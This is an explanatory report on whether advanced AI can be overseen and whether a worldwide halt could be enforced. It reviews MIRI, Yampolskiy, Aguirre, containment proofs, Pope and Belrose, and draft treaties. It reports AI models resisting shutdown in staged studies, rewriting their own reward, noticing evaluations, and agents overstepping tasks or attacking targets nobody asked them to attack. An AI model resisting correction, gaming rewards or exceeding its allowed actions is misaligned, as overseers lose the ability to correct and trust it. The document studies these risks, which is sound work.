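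A developer could try to train an agent to stop when told. MIRI doubts that this would last, because training rewards behaviour and may leave the agent with aims that only happen to produce that behaviour. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans ended up liking sugar, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. The analogy shows that training can go wrong in this way, but not how often it will. Unlike evolution, developers can change the training when they see a problem.

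As for the contest, MIRI asks readers to imagine a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, and so do about 190 years' worth of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would still take time, just as a car that is 100 times faster does not make a shopping trip 100 times faster. But it expects a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses humans at everything, to avoid much of this delay with careful planning and very small machines. That is the most speculative step, and even a decisive technological lead would not be enough to cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so an argument for extinction also has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

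Catastrophists think one failure may be final because of a limit of testing. A system that has no real chance of taking over can't show what it would do if it had one, just as watching a candidate play a board game reveals little about whether the candidate would abuse power. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here the first informative failure could leave them no chance to apply what they learned.

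How far this applies depends on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. If the change is gradual, developers should have many smaller failures to learn from, like AISI's testing incident in July 2026. MIRI replies that many of the problems that matter won't appear in weaker systems. Both points could be partly right, since a developer might learn a lot about containing agents from such incidents and still not know how a much stronger agent would behave.

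### Yampolskiy on prediction and monitoring

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that overseers will fail even before any contest begins. His paper *On monitorability of AI* (2024) defines monitorability more strictly than AISI does. It requires an observer to predict accurately, for any input, which advanced capabilities a system might show, early enough to intervene. Just 20 possible capabilities can combine in more than a million ways.

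Yampolskiy gives many reasons why nobody could oversee advanced AI. People react too slowly. Models acquire skills that nobody designed, and testers can't look for a skill they haven't thought of. A system might cooperate only until it is strong enough to stop cooperating, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. It might also behave differently because someone is watching. Goldwasser and colleagues have proved that a malicious developer could hide behaviour in a model so well that no efficient test would find it. Finally, the only way to learn what some processes will do is to run them.

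These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can foresee everything an advanced system will do, but they are weaker as an argument against monitoring in general. Forecasters cannot predict the weather in London three months ahead, but they can be sure that it won't be 60°C. Similarly, an overseer might be unable to predict an agent's next move and still know that it has no access to the bank account. The paper says that monitoring is impossible, but most of its arguments show that it is difficult and will miss things.

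Yampolskiy's earlier *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that control involves a trade-off. In the summary given by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a system that follows orders literally is unsafe, because people give bad or incomplete orders. A system that interprets orders sensibly is safer but less predictable, and one that acts on its own view of what people would approve of is no longer under their control. Literal obedience also leads to a paradox, since no system can obey the order "Disobey me". This has little practical importance, but the trade-off already affects ordinary agents, which are useful partly because they don't need exact instructions.

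### What computability theory proves

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents what looks like a mathematical proof that oversight must fail. The argument starts from a result about the halting problem that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. No program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

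Now suppose that someone has written a perfect harm-checker, Harm(*R*, *D*). It takes any program *R* with input *D*, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* will harm people. For any program *T* with input *I*, one can then write a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone.
2. Do something harmful.

HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if *T* stops. The harm-checker's verdict on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Since *T* could be any program, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

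Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program on any input. They conclude that no procedure can be guaranteed to contain it.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, accepts the theorem but not the conclusion. Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all programs, but an overseer has to deal with particular ones. Anyone can tell that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops will do no harm. Similarly, no method can settle every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras's theorem. Developers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Even *On Controllability of AI* notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

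An overseer can also block more than it strictly needs to. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if the overseer blocks everything harmful and allows everything else. An overseer that blocks whatever nobody has proved safe doesn't have to solve the halting problem, but it will stop some harmless programs from running.

Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers", programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, to illustrate how hard even tiny programs are to analyse. When they wrote, nobody had proved which program wins among those with five internal states. An online collaboration did so in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The proof supports CSER's point about particular programs, but it came 35 years after the discovery of the winning program, which fits on one line.

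The theorem therefore rules out a kind of guarantee that overseers have never had. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves observe that people use smartphones without proof that no app will start a nuclear war. They also accept that an approximate check might have an arbitrarily small error rate. They doubt that formal verification can help with superintelligence, since in 2021 it worked only for narrow uses such as train scheduling. Claude's proofs about software libraries show that formal verification can now be applied much more widely, but "harms humans" is still too vague to prove anything about. CSER also agrees that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

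### Aguirre and the slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that people will lose control of advanced AI. His *Control Inversion* (2025) first sets out five requirements for meaningful human control. Developers today meet most of them, at least partly, for the models they run on their own servers.

| Requirement | How far developers meet it with hosted models today |
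|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Partly: they can read a model's written reasoning but can't fully explain the model |
| Goal modification | Partly: they can retrain a model, but tests may not show whether its aims have changed |
| Behavioural boundaries | Usually: but agents overstepped their task in 10 of AISI's 122 test runs, with safeguards off |
| Decision override | Yes, if someone notices in time |
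| Emergency shutdown | Yes: Anthropic switched off two models on the day it received an order |

*Control Inversion* gives three arguments that nobody could meet these requirements with a superintelligence. First, trying to control it would put people in a contest with a faster and more capable system, and they would lose regardless of the limits they set at the start. Second, even if the system shared their aims perfectly, it would think too fast and too deeply for their control to mean much. Third, competition pushes companies to delegate more decisions to AI and neglect safeguards.

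The argument from speed does not assume that the AI is hostile. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. A year at the company feels to the chief executive like about a week. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, explains that well-meaning staff find ways to work around their boss because waiting for each decision would bring the company to a standstill.

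A chief executive in that position could still set budgets and forbid certain deals in advance, much as engineers fix the limits of a fuel injector, and this works as long as the limits cover the situations that come up. The chief executive could also order everyone to wait for approval. Waiting would do little harm if competitors waited too, but could ruin the company if they didn't, so Aguirre's argument from speed depends heavily on the one about competition. Aguirre also accepts that people might keep control of formally verified systems if they expanded the systems' capabilities slowly and with extreme care, though this would mean reversing most of the industry's current priorities.

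Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds the analogy "quite persuasive" and thinks the case is getting harder to rebut, because AI systems now do some of the things that Aguirre and others warned about for years.

### What experiments have found

Uuk and colleagues examined how strong that evidence is. They chose 19 influential studies of eight properties that could lead to a loss of control. Three of the researchers rated whether each study really measured the property, covered all of it, and had results that would apply outside the laboratory. Some studies dealt with more than one property, so there were 25 ratings.

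| Property | Meaning | Ratings for and against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Carrying out plans independently | 3–0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself to other computers and maintaining the copies | 1–1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an aim that matched the intended one only in training | 1–0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2–0 | Weakly plausible |
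| Reward hacking | Earning rewards in ways the developer did not intend | 2–0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2–0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 3–3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6–1 | Weakly plausible |

The verdicts describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the property is. In the studies of self-preservation, models resisted shutdown or changes to their values. But the researchers had built artificial crises, and in one study the model could keep its goal only by taking harmful action. The models may have been playing a role or solving the puzzle they were given. In one study of reward hacking, models that had learned to game easy tasks later rewrote their own reward in fewer than 1% of cases, but further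 training did not eliminate this behaviour.

The verdict of weak plausibility is more credible because it is less alarming than one might expect from its source. Uuk and two of the five co-authors work at the institute that Aguirre heads. They also favoured well-known studies, which probably tilted the sample towards striking results.

The evidence covers models only up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues' finding that it weighs slightly against situational awareness already looks out of date. In one of AISI's later tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered whether it was being evaluated, though that doesn't show deep self-knowledge.

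In AISI's July 2026 incident, the agents acted on the live internet, not in an artificial scenario. The incident is good evidence that agents can cross boundaries while pursuing a task, but not that they resist correction, because staff were able to end every run.

Uuk and colleagues stress that weak results from present systems don't disprove the theory, because the dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable ones. They add that the evidence may never become strong, because researchers could not responsibly test the worst capabilities under realistic conditions. This is reasonable, but if we can learn little about strong systems from good behaviour in weak ones, we can also learn less from bad behaviour than Clark suggests.

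### Where the two sides part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and found that the two arguments contradicted each other in 82% of pairs. They then looked for the root of each disagreement. On average, 40% of the roots concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and only 11% values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the result fits the findings of an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months.

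LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with new defences appearing along the way. He expects people's own AI assistants to filter out manipulative messages from other AIs, like spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more.

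The comparison leaves out the possibility that risk falls as people learn. If the chance of a final failure is 1% every year, failure is almost certain in the long run. But if the chance starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the total chance of failure never reaches 10%. LeCun's view implies that the risk will fall in this way, while Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and modifying themselves, which could raise the risk.

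Koçak and colleagues describe the underlying dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as a product whose makers can shape its behaviour, while pessimists tend to see it as a process whose results its makers cannot fully foresee. Evidence usually makes disputes about forecasts easier to settle, but if a failure could be final, the decisive evidence might arrive too late to use.

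Many people building advanced AI accept more of the catastrophist argument than their plans suggest. According to Amadori and colleagues, who work for groups that campaign or do research on AI risk, nearly all experts who expect superintelligence soon think that nobody could control it if it arrived before researchers had learned to align it with human aims. These experts disagree about whether researchers will learn this in time.

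### Why doubters of control ask for more of it

The people who most doubt that finished systems can be overseen often want the strictest central control over building them. MIRI calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, starting with an "off switch" for frontier development. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to "close the gates" to superintelligence. Even Yampolskiy suggests a centralised AI observatory and discusses how states could monitor treaties. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a less drastic plan, in which the major powers would agree to a "verified slowdown" so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year.

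Catastrophists want to stop advanced AI from being built, but a body too weak to control an AI might also be too weak to control every government and company that wants to build one. They reply that large training runs are easier to find and stop than copies of a finished model. MIRI's off switch would involve tracking the relevant hardware and restricting advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that once human-level AI is widely available, through a release or a breach, any guardrails will be "as good as gone".

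Much of the evidence on chips and open weights supports this answer, since a data centre is far easier to find than a file of model weights. An overseer of training is also up against companies and governments, whose people think no faster than the inspectors do, and it doesn't need to understand or outwit the AI.

The advantage shrinks, however, as algorithmic progress makes the training runs that an overseer has to find smaller and harder to detect. The overseer would also have to know when to stop them, and MIRI itself says that the point of no return is difficult to predict.

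## Could a worldwide halt be enforced?

MIRI's call for a halt comes with a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how states could stop AI from becoming more capable while people kept using existing models. The halt would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

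A halt in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition and bring in other states by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions. They would also be the first members of the council that runs the agreement.

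### What the treaty would forbid

The draft sets two limits on training compute. The times in the table assume that an H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training and that a frontier data centre does 3 × 10^20.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time in a frontier data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No restrictions | Up to 18 days | Up to 33 seconds |
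| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years | 33 seconds to 56 minutes |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than 5 years | More than 56 minutes |

The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

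Under the treaty, a cluster outside monitored data centres could have at most the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. One cluster of that size would need five years to reach the upper limit. A hundred of them working together with no loss of efficiency could reach it in 18 days, so the treaty would also restrict research on distributed training.

The coalition would have to find the chips that already exist. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers, and could demand to inspect suspicious sites. New chips are easier to track and will soon provide most of the world's computing power. But the old ones would still matter, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

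Inspectors at data centres would check that chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Chip meters that could do this automatically are years away, so inspectors would at first need constant physical access.

The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Without that ban, and with efficiency improving sixfold a year, in about two and a half years developers could match one of today's 10^26-operation models while staying within the 10^24 limit. Work on narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

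Scher and colleagues believe this would have been technically enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025. They also say the political will did not exist.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett (2026) asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments could still impose such a halt if they waited. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, lists 15 developments that would make a halt harder or impossible, sorts them into four groups, and judges how reversible each development would be.

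| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production | Cheats defeating chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; new types of AI or longer running times | Distributed training; failure of research limits | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people | None | None |
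| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; a less favourable balance of power | Company lobbying; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

The five developments in the first column all involve new knowledge or new models, which nobody can take back. Most of the reversible developments are political. Governments that refuse inspections today could allow them in five years, but by then inspectors might have much more to find.

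The developments also reinforce each other. Suppose the 16-chip limit is just low enough when the treaty begins, but research continues and the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by two-thirds each year. After one year, the limit has to drop to five chips. After two and a half years, even a single H100 is too powerful to leave unmonitored. Inspections that began with data centres would have to extend to universities, small companies and eventually private homes.

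States are more likely to refuse such intrusive inspections. A state that keeps inspectors out can also continue banned research, which improves the algorithms further and lowers the safe limit again.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A government might try to have a developer delete a dangerous model, but Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Weights are easy to copy, and ordinary training already puts copies on many chips and saves snapshots along the way. Inspectors could watch a company erase every copy it had declared and still not know whether others existed. Even tamper-proof training records might not settle the matter, since a developer can secretly take a copy more easily than any outside thief.

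Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch inference as well as training. Inference is much harder to monitor because it takes far fewer chips. The largest open-weight models of 2026 fit on 16 H100s, the number the treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring.

The treaty therefore works best if it begins before anyone has trained a dangerous model, and it may already be too late for that. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a catastrophic one, even if it could not cause a catastrophe itself. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so some current models may come close to meeting that definition.

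Barnett sees no way to recognise the last safe moment for a halt, so governments can't plan to wait for it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and nobody can yet measure whether a model is good enough at AI research to set off rapid progress. Governments might discover only afterwards that they had passed the point of no return.

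This is a good reason to prepare early, but it applies equally well in any year and doesn't show how much a government should give up. Barnett deals with this by recommending first steps that would require governments to give up fairly little and would not stop AI development: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, funding research on monitoring, making developers report new capabilities, and exchanging information with rivals.

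### What nuclear inspectors can count

Barnett's main precedent for inspections between rivals is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons despite deep mistrust. New START, the last of these treaties, capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers carrying 1,550 warheads, and let each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Under the first START treaty, crews cut up old bombers and left the pieces in the open, where the other side's satellites could see them.

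The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material, compare it with the country's accounts, and leave seals and cameras behind. They aim to notice if 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

| Question | Missiles | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
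|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can find it | No |
| Can its owner copy it? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can inspectors confirm its destruction? | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Does it have civilian uses? | Hardly any | Power and medicine | Very many | Very many |

Chips fit the nuclear model quite well. Like enriched uranium, they come from a few very complex plants, and an inspector can check their serial numbers against a list. Ansari uses the IAEA as the standard for chip security, and describes Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

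The comparison works less well for how chips are used. The same chip can be used to answer homework questions or train a banned model, so inspectors would have to check what chips are doing as well as count them. Small violations could also matter more. A country that hid 20 warheads would barely change the balance with a rival that had 1,550, but a single secret training run might produce a superintelligence.

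Nuclear inspections have also failed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. Inspections between great powers last only as long as both sides want them. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

Negotiators could make an AI treaty more robust by combining several kinds of check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), which Barnett cites, proposes six layers. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If each layer missed half of all violations, independently of the others, all six would miss only 1 in 64. At a secret site, where inspectors had attached no devices and received no signals from the chips,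 only the three layers that rely on people might help, and together they would miss 1 in 8.

### What governments are discussing

Of the current political proposals, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would order a halt. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

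The bill would bind developers in the United States, but not those in China. It would direct the US government to seek international agreements, which other countries might not sign. It is unlikely to pass in a Congress with Republican majorities, although some employees of leading AI companies support it.

Even if the bill passed, its definition of superintelligence could cause trouble. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, says the term covers systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Some models already on sale arguably meet that description. The new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so it would face the same problem of proving that no copies remained.

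The United States and China have agreed to much less. At their September meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The two countries also plan to share good practice in testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

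The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. They did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement might reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it does not limit training or require either side to admit inspectors.

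Britain wants a wider agreement, called the Manchester Compact, during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

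The compact doesn't yet bind anyone. G20 agreements are normally political promises, so even a signed text would probably depend on each government passing its own laws. The compact also aims to make AI development safer, not to stop it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the plan needs the support of the United States and China, which will be difficult to get if Trump still opposes global rules.

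### Secret projects

If the great powers agreed to a halt, military sites would be among the hardest places to inspect. A state may have AI chips in secret data centres, and would have to show its rivals that it wasn't using them for banned training. It would also have to show that it had no classified research programme, which is hard to prove even when true.

A secret site wouldn't have to be very large. With 10,000 H100s, a state could complete a run of 10^26 operations in under ten months. Those chips would equal about 1.5% of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Satellite images, electricity data and sales records would give rivals some evidence without a visit. If rivals didn't trust that evidence, a state could disconnect its chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, but then it couldn't use them.

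Whether a state would be tempted to cheat depends on what its leaders believe. Suppose there is a probability *p* that other states will discover and stop a secret project in time. If success would be worth *G* to the cheating state and getting caught would cost it *L*, cheating pays when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

If the gain is ten times the loss, other states need at least a 91% chance of stopping the project to deter it. But if the leaders think superintelligence would kill everyone, including them, the gain is negative and they have no reason to cheat even if they would never get caught.

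A halt would therefore be fairly stable while the governments involved shared MIRI's fears, but it would become fragile once one of them thought it could control the AI it built. Barnett expects leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies to be willing to punish violations too. That seems right for the leaders who sign the treaty, but a halt lasting decades would also need their successors' support.

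A country could also leave the treaty openly and start training at once, because it would still have its chips. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories, which might give other countries a decade or more to respond. They chose the milder version because it lets people keep using existing AI and is easier to agree on politically.

### Policing research

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict. Interviewing them would not cost much. If there were 10,000 researchers, and an inspector spent a day on each of them four times a year, about 180 inspectors could do the work.

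The harder problem is that a single idea can greatly reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. Another advance of that size would reduce a safe limit of 16 chips to two, and its inventor could explain it in a short paper. Researchers could also move to a country that refused to cooperate. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, interviewing people would reveal much less.

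A halt would also hold back science. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and want the ban to be as narrow as possible. But inspectors would often find it hard to tell whether research would help only specialised AI, since a better way to train a self-driving car might also improve a language model. Governments have restricted research before, including work on nuclear weapons, but the banned AI research would be much closer to ordinary computer science.

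### The danger of the enforcer

A body strong enough to enforce the halt could also abuse its power. It would know where the world's AI chips were, decide who could train a model and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. They suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards.

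This reply is strong if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away or impossible, people would live under the new controls for years to prevent something that wouldn't have happened in that time anyway. Shared control is also a limited safeguard when the council starts with only two members, both of which already have advanced AI and would decide what everyone else could build.

Barnett says that in extreme cases states might have to use military force to disrupt AI development, as some have done to stop nuclear programmes. That threat might deter a small country, but the United States and China could not credibly make it against each other without risking nuclear war.

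## Why do control optimists think that oversight can work?

Control optimists claim that people can control AI systems and that somebody can control the AI industry. Either claim could be true without the other. If nobody can control the industry, a careless company will do damage even while careful companies control their own models. If the systems themselves can't be controlled, a regulator with power over every developer will have only one useful order to give, which is to stop building them.

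### Easier to control than people?

The best-known argument that AI systems can be controlled is *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher. They put the risk of AI causing human extinction at 1%, or "a tail risk worth considering", according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), a reply from a much more pessimistic researcher.

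Pope starts from how little control people have over one another. An employer can pay, persuade or threaten a worker, but the worker remembers earlier attempts and may resign. An AI developer decides everything a model sees, and can try thousands of instructions without the model remembering any of them. Parents influence a small part of what their children learn from, while a developer selects all of a model's training data, decides what to reward and can test the result in millions of situations. People can alter each other's brain activity, in Pope's example by getting someone drunk, and a developer can alter a model's internal activity while it is running.

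Belrose and Pope call an AI a "white box" because its developer can read every weight and calculate how a small change to any of them would alter the output, which no teacher can do with a pupil's brain.

Research on controlling AI should also be easier than research on controlling people. An AI researcher can restore a model to its exact original state and repeat an experiment with one detail changed, which a psychologist can't do because the experiment changes the human subject. A method that works on one copy of a model also works on all the others. Pope pointed out that spending $50 million to make a single worker perfectly obedient would be a poor investment, but that it would be well worth spending that much on an AI that a company can copy.

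Pope also rejected two catastrophist arguments about training. One is that a model could have almost any aim and still do well in training, because it would work out that pleasing its trainers served that aim. Pope replied that training favours the shortest chain of computation that produces the right answer, and that a model that reasoned from a hidden aim to good behaviour would need a longer chain than one that simply behaved well.

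The other argument is the "sharp left turn", in which an AI suddenly becomes far more capable and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Catastrophists point to humans, who went from stone tools to space travel while their genes barely changed. Pope's essay against this scenario won a $50,000 prize in 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. Pope argues that humans leapt ahead because they began to pass on what they had learned. Until then, most of that learning was lost with each death. AI training, on Pope's account, has no comparable store of lost learning to draw on.

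### How the argument has aged

Pope's prediction about research has held up best. AISI could run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models and compare what every agent did, a kind of repeated experiment that criminologists can't run on human offenders.

Control over a model's inputs has become less useful. A model that can recognise a test from its contents doesn't have to remember earlier ones, and Claude Mythos 5.2 often considers whether it is being tested. Developers can still read every weight, but this has not led them to understand the weights, and Anthropic's interpretability team no longer makes a full explanation its main aim.

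Copying a model can both help and hinder oversight. If one employee in a company of 1,000 is dishonest, the other 999 may notice and report it, but if the company runs 1,000 copies of a model with a hidden fault, every copy has that fault.

Pope's reply on hidden aims remains untested. The studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed found models deceiving people to achieve a goal, but mostly in situations that researchers had staged. Pope's argument has probably weakened since 2023, because newer models can do much longer chains of reasoning internally. If long chains are easy for a model, training should favour short ones less strongly.

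In 2023, users were already persuading chatbots to break their developers' rules. Pope saw this as evidence of control, because the chatbot was obeying whoever had influenced it last. Pope compared people who concluded that AI was hard to control to someone who watches table tennis and decides that the ball turns round by itself. This is a fair point about the chatbots, but an overseer needs them to obey the right people. It also doesn't cover the incidents of 2026, in which agents at AISI and OpenAI went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

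### Does good behaviour carry over?

A developer can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so control through training depends on generalisation, meaning that what the model learns in some situations also governs its behaviour in others.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested this at Anthropic on older Claude models. It measured misbehaviour with fictional dilemmas that gave the model a chance to act badly. Training a model on similar dilemmas taught it how to behave in that kind of story, which improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits.

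They then trained the model on something quite different from the test: advising people who faced ethical dilemmas. This cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though it had only practised giving advice. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. One plausible explanation is that an adviser has to give reasons, and reasons apply to more situations than examples do.

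This is some of the best evidence for the optimists, but Lindsey's account of Anthropic's priorities in December was less encouraging. Lindsey said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two claims are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that training can carry over to a very different situation, while Lindsey was describing how often it does. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement, not a measured result, but it comes from someone who studies what training does to Claude and has no obvious reason to disparage it.

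The failed method in *Teaching Claude Why* also shows how a developer can get a good score by training on cases like the official test, without making the model any safer elsewhere. An overseer should therefore keep some of its tests secret, as examiners do, and change them often.

### A small number of companies

The optimists' second claim, that somebody can control the industry, rests largely on economies of scale. AI systems become more capable when developers spend more on them, so having a lot of money is one of the best ways to build a very powerful AI, as Pope argued in 2023. OpenAI, for example, began as a non-profit and created a profit-making arm because it needed investors' money. If only a few companies can afford to compete, an overseer has only a few to watch, and the chips they depend on make them easier to find.

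The number of frontier developers in 2026 depends on the definition. Six companies signed the White House accord, including Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker. Four of the other five, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside the companies that build them. The accord's five model developers and China's four main open-weight developers make nine companies in two countries. A looser definition would include others, such as MiniMax, but it would be hard to reach even 30.

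An overseer could cope with 12 companies. If it put ten evaluators in each, it would need 120 people, fewer than many local councils employ. Ownership of the hardware is also becoming more concentrated.

But the economic argument applies only to the companies at the frontier at a given time. Open models match the cyber skills of closed ones within months, and after that the number of companies that could train such a model matters much less than the number of people who can download one. Having few companies at the frontier also doesn't make them cautious. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that America's frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

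Optimists also disagree about the concentration of AI power. Pope warned that economies of scale could put obedient AI in few hands, giving governments and companies more power than they have ever had, and thought that societies might never recover. Yann LeCun's optimism relies on his prediction, in the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, that breakthroughs will spread too quickly through the industry for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. If he is right, there will be more and more companies to oversee, which doesn't trouble optimists who don't want a central overseer.

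### Amodei's proposal to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, sets out the most detailed optimist plan from inside the industry. It argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The second is that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

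The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.
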